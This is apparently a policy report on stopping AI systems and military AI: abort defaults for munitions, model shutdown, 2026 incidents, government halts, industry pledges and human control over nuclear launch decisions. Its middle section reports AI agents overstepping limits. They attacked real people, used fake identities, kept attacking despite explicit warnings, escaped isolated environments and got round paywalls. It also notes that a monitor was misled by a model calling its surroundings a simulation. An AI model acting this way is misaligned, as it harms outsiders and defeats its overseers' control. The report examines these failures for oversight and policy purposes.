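Suppose an army launches 100 munitions, jamming cuts contact with 60, and operators would have vetoed 5% of the attacks. If the munitions abort on losing contact, the army loses 57 attacks that its operators would have allowed. If they continue, three attacks go ahead that operators would have stopped. Many commanders would accept those three. A reasonable compromise is to set the default by location, so that a munition aborts near a town but continues over an empty plain. Both sides in Ukraine partly avoid the problem by flying drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers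 cannot affect, though the fibre can snag and limits the drone's range.

In a swarm, the main limit on intervention is usually the operator's attention. If forty munitions each pick one target over 20 minutes, the operator has a decision to check every 30 seconds on average, which is manageable if each check takes 20 seconds. But attacks tend to cluster. If ten munitions pick targets in the same minute, the operator can check only three. A single command that stops the whole swarm is technically simple, but it gives up many good attacks to prevent one bad one, so the operator will hesitate to send it. An army could reduce that loss by dividing the swarm into groups of five with a separate abort for each.

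Some officers object that a remote off-switch is a weakness, because an enemy who learned the command could switch off a whole force at once. Enemies have intercepted military links before. In 2009 the US military found that Iraqi militants had been watching unencrypted video from its Predator drones. Armies can limit the danger by giving each munition its own key and by building a receiver that accepts only "stop". An attacker who broke one key could then stop that munition but could not redirect it.

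The objection that an enemy could forge a "stop" command is stronger for defensive weapons. An attacking army that receives a forged command fails to hit one lorry, but a ship's crew might die if the command stopped their gun while a missile was approaching. An onboard switch that no radio signal can reach is better for such guns, and their crews are close enough to use it.

Another state can verify little of this. Inspectors could open a mine and test its timer, or watch a demonstration in which a munition obeys an abort command, but they could not be sure what the munition is set to do when it loses contact, because a technician can change that setting after they leave. Investigators can learn a little from wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia, where they found no link to an operator. The deactivation pledges in the US-led declaration on military AI and in NATO's principles do not provide for inspections.

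### What it takes to stop a model

A general-purpose model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Its developer runs many copies of that file on many servers, so there is no single machine to unplug. "Stopping the model" can mean several things.

| Action | Who can take it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| End one task | The user or the company running it | Messages, accounts and programs left on other people's systems |
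| Cut off one customer | The developer or a cloud company | Every other customer's use |
| Withdraw the model from sale | The developer, by choice or on a government's order | Use inside the developer, and any stolen copy |
| Halt a training run | The developer | Earlier versions saved during training |
| Delete the weights | Whoever holds them | Copies held by anyone else |

Agents make even the first of these harder. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Ending the task prevents further steps but does not undo those already taken.

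Nobody can halt every copy of a model with open weights, which its developer has published for anyone to download. The developer can remove the file and a government can forbid companies to offer it, but people who already have a copy can keep running it offline. A halt on closed models therefore gives only limited time before open models catch up. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

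### Models that did not stop

In July 2026 UK AISI had to halt one of its own tests. Its staff had set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network and run it 122 times. In ten of those runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

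The conditions were unusual. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking, and nobody had told the models not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear unsolvable within the permitted limits. However, the model misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed.

Three of the four questions had good answers. The staff had full authority over the test, and within about an hour of learning of the behaviour they ended every run, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to the most capable models. The signal was the weak point. The behaviour started on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not detect the odd traffic leaving the system until 28 July. Switching the model off also did not remove what it had left behind. One agent had left public messages and instructions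 that later agents found and used, and the institute needed help from GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what remained.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling Mythos 5 that its target was real would have stopped it. The researchers replayed the scenario with a simulated internet and edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the volunteer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model attacked in every sample they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

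A written instruction therefore worked most of the time. With only 25 samples, the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%, and an instruction from the user might work better than a line in a summary. Even so, few people would accept a safety control that failed this often. The models' own answers were not a reliable warning either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers think this was partly because it noticed more often that it might be in a test.

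Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events, in which nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the exercise. The company had already examined four incidents of its own, in which a faulty setup gave Claude models internet access during tests that were supposed to have none. Anthropic found that the models broke into real systems in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. One research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real. That was partly luck, since it mostly continued when the researchers reran it from earlier points. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and then broke into other organisations' systems. It might have done less damage if it had had a stop button, which developers usually think of as something for people.

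Nobody intervened in the Opus 4.6 case while it was happening, in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, about seven months later. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that they block a suspicious action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. This allows intervention in time, provided that the monitor recognises the action as suspicious. Anthropic also reports that monitors which read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk.

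Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) concerns milder behaviour outside hacking exercises, some of it on websites of American government agencies. Claude sometimes worked around a tool's limits, or a demand for payment or an access token, instead of stopping. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real site. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and briefed the White House, which then directed AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

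These cases are less dramatic than a supply of fake identities, but they may be more informative about everyday intervention. Most limits on an office assistant are ordinary, such as a paywall or a blocked page, and they control the assistant only if it treats them as instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that people increasingly give models long tasks and leave them unsupervised.

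Anthropic responded by cutting internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Isolation is the most dependable precaution, but it can also fail. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and break into the AI platform Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

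Other governments can tell when a model is withdrawn from the market because their citizens lose access, but not whether the developer's staff still use it or how many copies exist. Britain knew as much as it did about Mythos 5 because its institute had run the test and then examined unredacted transcripts with Anthropic. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to staff and records for an independent investigation of the earlier incidents. Most countries have no such institute and depend on what companies and a few other governments publish.

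### Governments that order a halt

The United States showed in June 2026 how fast a government can act. On 12 June, only days after Anthropic's model Fable 5 went on sale, officials ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*. The company then cut off all customers, saying the order's net effect was that it "must abruptly disable" both models, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Presumably it could not sort its customers by nationality at such short notice.

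The suspension lasted several weeks and relied on export controls, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to the suspended model's. So a government can halt a commercial model, at least when the developer is within its jurisdiction and cooperates. But export controls are an odd tool for this because they concern who may use a model, not whether it is safe, and an American criminal could have exploited the same flaw. Foreign customers also lost the service without their governments having any say, which gives those governments a reason to want an international procedure or a model of their own.

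The European Commission has had broader powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its sources of information about possible problems include developers' incident reports and alerts from a panel of independent scientists.

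This power makes clear who can act and on what signal. It is less certain that they can act in time, because a proper evaluation takes far longer than an agent needs to cause harm. The power is strong against a company with European customers but weak against copies that people have already downloaded, since a recall cannot remove files from private computers. It is better suited to a persistently unsafe model than to an emergency, which the developer has to handle in the first hours.

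### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards, so the decision to halt a model rests with the company that would lose most from halting it.

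The companies kept the procedural part of the pledge fairly well. They had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks that year, though several had published late. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaching the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google said it was honouring them.

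The promise to stop has weakened. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped an earlier promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Both companies had an argument, since a halt by the most careful developer might hand the lead to a less careful one. But a threshold that moves when a competitor crosses it does little to limit risk, although the signatories had accepted it as a limit.

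No signatory appears to have abandoned a model because it crossed an intolerable threshold. The closest case came after the July incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping. Anthropic moved staff to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual job. This was a real intervention, but outsiders could not check it while it was happening, and the cause was poor security in testing rather than a published risk threshold.

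### Red lines and proposals to slow down

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits for AI by the end of 2026. One suggested limit would ban building any system that people cannot immediately shut down once they lose control of it. As of early December 2026, governments had not concluded such an agreement. A separate open letter called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. It had more than 50,000 signatories when AI Safety Newsletter covered it.

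The shutdown limit, which requires that a model can be shut down, is attractive because people can test it by cutting the power to a test system and seeing whether it stops. But an open-weight model fails the limit on the day of its release, even if it is harmless, because nobody can shut down every copy. Governments would have to restrict the limit to models above some level of danger, and the main difficulty is agreeing on that level.

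On 28 July 2026, the day UK AISI discovered its incident, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

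The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow or halt automated research before anyone needs to do so. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they were not calling for a pause. The blogger thezvi strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* but would have gone somewhat further.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that cannot risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather keep going even if it knew that the others had slowed down, so only an enforceable rule would hold. But if each would willingly slow down once it was sure of the others, trustworthy information would be enough. The letter suggests that at least some of the companies would do so, though signing it required no sacrifice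 from them.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out competitors. This is a fair concern about audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but it applies less to the waiting period, which would affect only companies with a much stronger model.

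The waiting period would give evaluators time to find problems like those in July, which the institute's staff took three days to notice and months to analyse. But if only American companies waited, they might lose their lead after two generations, because two 90-day waits add up to about six months and UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months between closed and open models on hacking tasks. The case for the delay is therefore much stronger if Chinese developers accept it too.

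Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that companies agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Pachocki suggested using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words.

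A single number such as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, appeals to negotiators because they can write it into an agreement. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves at tasks by trial and error. This training can make an agent considerably better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan's objection seems right if perplexity is the only test, but weaker if perplexity only triggers a fuller evaluation.

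### Could the United States and China check on each other?

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on technology. When the two sides talked again in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, Reuters reported that November. The dispute over distillation concerns copying models rather than stopping them. Scientists had got further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

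A treaty on pacing AI development would need ways to detect cheating. Satellites can find large data centres and their cooling equipment, and export records give a rough count of advanced chips. Neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the building could learn more from power use and network traffic, but both governments would fear that the inspectors were also stealing trade or military secrets.

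A waiting period would be even harder to verify, because an observer would need to know that the developer's own researchers were not secretly using the finished model. Evaluators working inside the company might notice such use. But neither the United States nor China is likely to accept the other's evaluators in its laboratories soon, so a first agreement would probably have to cover things both can see from outside, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the date a model goes on sale.

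## Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima in November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This is the best-known agreement on AI between the United States and China, but it is one sentence long and neither side can verify that the other is complying. It also covers only the decision itself, which is the last step in a longer process, and AI could influence every earlier step.

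### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Leaders learn of an attack and order a response through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a network of sensors, computers, staff and radio links.

| Stage | What AI might do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Judge whether a satellite or radar signal is a missile | It takes something harmless for a launch, or misses a real one |
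| Analysis | Combine reports and estimate what the enemy intends | It presents a guess as a finding |
| Planning | Propose targets and compare options | It leaves out the option of waiting |
| Communications | Route messages around damage and detect forgeries | An order to cancel doesn't arrive, or a false order does |
| Launch authority | Order an attack by itself | Nobody is in a position to refuse |

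A pledge about launch authority does not cover the first four stages. Suppose software reports 200 incoming missiles with 99% confidence and generates three plans for retaliation, and a president has six minutes to choose one. A person would still make the decision, but almost everything the president knew about the attack would have come from the software.

The US military already uses AI somewhere in this process. In March 2026, the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help it interpret large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The command handles many kinds of data, so this doesn't establish that AI assesses missile warnings. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warned that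 the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of both nuclear plans and the key decisions. The danger is probably greater in early warning than in planning. Officers can check a plan for months before anyone needs it, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less.

Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s also known as the Dead Hand, is the closest any state is known to have come to automatic launch. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. The officers could still refuse to launch, but they would have known little about the war beyond what the sensors showed. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in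 service.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite alert that the United States had launched a missile. Alerts for four more missiles followed, and the computer rated the information as highly reliable. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later traced the alerts to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

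Petrov controlled no missiles, and Soviet leaders would have had to decide on any response, so the popular claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war goes too far. His contribution was to stop a false warning from reaching them as a real one. He had several reasons for doubt:

- He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles.
- He knew that the satellite system was new and did not trust it.
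- Staff who examined the satellite's images could not see a missile.
- Ground radar showed nothing, although missiles would have needed several more minutes to come within its range.

Even so, he later put the odds at about even.

None of these reasons came from the software that raised the alarm. Suppose a duty officer today relies on one AI system that reads the satellite and radar data, issues the warning and explains it. The officer may still find it strange that an attack would involve only five missiles, but the system could offer a plausible reason, such as a limited strike on command posts. Automation bias makes it harder to distrust a system that has been right for years. The satellite images and radar data no longer provide a separate check if the officer sees them only through the system's summary.

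A calculation with invented figures shows how much the separate check is worth. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds of an attack as follows:

odds after = odds before × (*a* / *b*)

where *a* is the chance of seeing that evidence if the attack is real and *b* the chance of seeing it if there is none. Say the chance of an attack on a tense night is one in 10,000. The satellite system raises an alarm in 99% of real attacks and on 0.1% of nights without one. A separate radar crew reports missiles in 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms.

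| What the officer learns after the alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 9% |
| The radar crew reports missiles | 90% |
| The radar crew reports nothing | 0.5% |
| The AI system that raised the alarm explains why it is right | 9% |

The last figure assumes that the system can explain a false alarm as convincingly as a true one. In that case *a* and *b* are equal, and the explanation does not change the probability of an attack. An officer who treats the explanation like a report from the radar crew will think an attack is 90% likely when the actual probability is 9%.

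So the same person probably could not do what Petrov did, at least without another way to check the facts. The United States has long looked for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radar. An AI system that merges their data before anyone sees it would remove much of that protection, and a second system built on the same model might repeat the first one's mistakes.

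AI could also improve early warning. Software trained to recognise sunlight reflected off clouds might not have raised the alarm in 1983, and faster analysis could give leaders a few more minutes to think. But the Lima sentence does not distinguish between good and bad uses of AI in early warning. If a Soviet officer had passed on an AI system's false alarm and the leadership had ordered a strike, a person would still have made the decision.

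### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Britain, France and the United States made their main promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons in 2022. In June Britain promised in a policy paper that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. In July all three governments submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), undertaking to keep human control of, and involvement in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The United States made a similar promise to keep a human "in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review that October.

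The word "informing" matters because, on a plain reading, it covers early warning and analysis, which the Lima sentence leaves out. But the promise doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so an analyst who forwards an AI summary without checking it is arguably involved.

These are political commitments, and none of the three governments appears to have withdrawn them. The French president who made the promise is still in office, but Britain has since changed its governing party and the United States its president. The American position also has some support in a defence law of December 2024, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. A new president can replace a posture review but needs Congress to change a law. However, the principle in the law covers only carrying out the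 decision, not the advice that leads to it.

The agreement with China took longer. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks before the Lima meeting. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. The leaders did not sign a joint text. Each government published its own summary, and the Chinese one echoed the American point, Dawn reported.

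Its standing under Donald Trump is less clear. In May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* suggested that Trump and Xi Jinping could reaffirm it. They met in Beijing that month, but neither side's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology issues, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

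After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding is broader than the 2024 Lima statement and ought to cover it, since a nuclear strike is plainly a major military operation. But the reported remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, and involving a human is a lower standard than human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Neither government has disowned the Lima statement, so it probably still stands, but Trump and Xi do not seem to have repeated it.

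In September 2026 the United States and China announced more practical measures, regular talks on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a link would be of limited help to an officer in Petrov's position, because a government would deny launching missiles even if it had. It could help more if one side's software visibly malfunctioned and its government wanted to explain before the other side reacted.

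Russia, India and Pakistan do not appear to have made a comparable pledge about AI. Russian doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision to the president. It also lists "reliable" data about a missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use, so it matters who or what judges the data reliable. India's 2003 doctrine allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise nuclear retaliation. Pakistan assigns the decision to a National Command Authority of political and military leaders. In 2025 its defence minister called for a ban on military AI without meaningful human control, which would logically cover nuclear weapons. All three countries' rules leave the final decision to people but don't limit the use of AI in earlier stages.

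North Korea's 2022 nuclear law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers have orders in advance, not that a computer launches the missiles.

### The General Assembly and the treaty reviews

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the verb "demands", the resolution is a recommendation. It covers the whole command system, so it goes well beyond the Lima sentence quoted in its preamble.

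The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations record, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, and so must India and Pakistan if the paper's term includes states outside the NPT.

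The three Western governments had already promised human involvement, so they are unlikely to have objected to the principle itself. A nuclear-armed state might resist other parts of the resolution, which applies its demand to every part of NC3, would require governments to publish how they put human control into practice, and treats such measures as a stopgap until disarmament. Its call for common understandings in multilateral forums would also conflict with the general American objection to global governance of AI.

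The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026. By then it had also come up at the NPT review conference in New York, where negotiators dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command from the draft. InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. The conference then failed to agree on an outcome document, as the previous two had, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence on Iran's nuclear ambitions, and AI was not the main reason for the failure. Even if the conference had agreed on a document, it would probably have included nothing on AI in nuclear command.

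On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Why the launch decision was easier to agree on

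Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI may have more potential in the nuclear domain than in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. So far this seems true of the launch decision, but not of nuclear command as a whole. Nine states opposed the 2025 resolution on nuclear command, whereas only five had opposed the first autonomous weapons resolution in committee.

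Shared interest only partly explains why states have committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Both sides would lose a nuclear war that started by mistake, while a faster drone helps one army at the other's expense. But a false alarm also endangers both sides, and only the United States, Britain and France have made any commitment about the information that reaches a leader. If shared interest were enough, there would be more agreement on early warning.

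Existing practice and the small concession involved explain the pattern better. Presidents already keep the launch decision for themselves and have little reason to give it to software, so the Lima sentence did not require either government to dismantle or delay anything. Limits on autonomous weapons would affect drones that armies already use, and a demand covering all of NC3 might affect the data tools that US Strategic Command calls integral. The pledge would be a larger concession for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because an automatic response is meant to ensure retaliation even if they die. Neither Russia, which has Perimeter, nor North Korea, which has its 2022 law, has made the pledge. This is consistent with that explanation, but two cases are weak evidence, and both governments have other reasons to avoid texts that Washington favours.

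The lack of verification also made the Lima sentence easier to accept, since neither government had to open its command system to the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Geneva elements on autonomous weapons provide for no inspections either, and delegates still argued over the order of "control" and "judgement". The Lima sentence also needed the agreement of only two governments, while any of 128 could have blocked the Geneva text.

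A promise to continue an existing practice is still useful if the practice comes under pressure. If faster missiles cut the warning time to a few minutes, some officers will propose automating the response, and others could then cite the promise against them. The promise would help more if governments added that a warning must reach the leader by at least two independent routes, with AI processing no more than one. Outsiders could not verify that addition either, and it would be a bigger concession than the Lima sentence, because it would limit how far a military could merge its sensor data.

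## Voluntary commitments on military AI and how states carry them out

Like the Lima statement, most of what governments have agreed about military AI is a political commitment that nobody verifies. The main texts are NATO's 2021 principles, the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 and the outcome documents of the three REAIM summits. They cover autonomous weapons and other military AI, including the targeting software that the Geneva text leaves out.

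### What the texts promise

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable", requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO reused most of this wording in the six principles it adopted in October 2021. The United States used it again in February 2023, when it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first REAIM summit.

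The commitment on deactivation later became weaker. Under the February version, states were to design military AI so that people could deactivate a system that behaved in unintended ways. Under the final version, from November 2023, states are to have "appropriate safeguards" against failures, and deactivation is only an example, so a state could claim to comply without an off-switch if it had another safeguard. The revision also dropped a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. Both changes probably made the text easier to endorse.

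The Declaration's other measures include legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, documentation that defence staff can audit, and training to reduce automation bias. The table compares the Declaration's key words with those of the other texts.

| Text | Oversight | Accountability | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2021 | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" | "Clear human responsibility shall apply" | Yes, if a system shows unintended behaviour |
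| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications" | "A responsible human chain of command and control" | Yes, as an example of a safeguard |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | "Human oversight", given people's limited time and capacity | Use must not undermine accountability | General safeguards only |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | "Appropriate human involvement" | Can "never be transferred to machines" | General safeguards only |
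| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement | States and individuals "remain accountable" | No |

The A Coruña text, which REAIM calls *Pathways to Action*, would be the most useful to an investigator because it recommends audit trails, incident reports, digital forensics and post-operation reviews. It also lists fatigue among the factors that should determine how people are involved, which matters to an officer checking target lists late in a shift. It names loss of control as a risk but has no clause on switching a system off, and it only "invites" governments, companies and others to act.

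Türkiye endorsed the A Coruña text, including its call for traceability, seven months before it put its reservations about the Geneva report on record. The two positions are compatible because the A Coruña text is not a draft treaty. Governments seem more willing to accept specific wording when they don't expect it to become law.

### Who joined and who stayed away

NATO decides by consensus, so all 30 members at the time accepted its AI principles. In October 2022 the alliance set up a review board to turn them into a certification standard. NATO bought a version of the Maven targeting system in 2025, so the principles are now directly relevant to how its own headquarters choose targets.

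Forty-seven states had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2023, as Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. About a year later there were 58 endorsers, not including China, Russia or India. In follow-up organised by the United States, the endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Although the Declaration still stands, the United States has since suspended its work on it despite considerable support among like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

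REAIM has lost support among the largest military powers. The United States endorsed the outcomes of the first two summits, in The Hague and Seoul, while China endorsed only the first. Neither endorsed the outcome of the third, in A Coruña. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, counted more than 50 endorsers for The Hague and more than 60 for Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the summit, and the Spanish government's later list, in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names.

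India, Israel, Brazil, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on that list. The last four border Russia and might fear limits on weapons they could need, although Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the text.

Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitate. A researcher at the UN's disarmament institute thought that others were uncomfortable with the more concrete wording. Russia was absent because the organisers did not invite it after its invasion of Ukraine. Just Security reports that Russia called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions.

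The summits have no permanent body that checks what endorsers do. RSIS doubted in February 2026 that there would be a fourth summit, but in June Kenya offered to host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The General Assembly's separate track

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly. In November 2024 the First Committee approved their first resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted it that December as resolution 79/239. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, as Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) recount in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*. The resulting report came out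 in June 2025.

A year later the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The resolution set up the informal exchanges of June 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. China voted in favour. Overall support had hardly changed, but the United States had moved from supporting the process to opposing it. It argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty.

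At the exchanges, governments and experts discussed proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information-sharing and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, the Arms Control Association reports. They did not agree on any. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries, according to NDTV. The Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch legal research centre, noted growing recognition that decision-support systems need separate attention.

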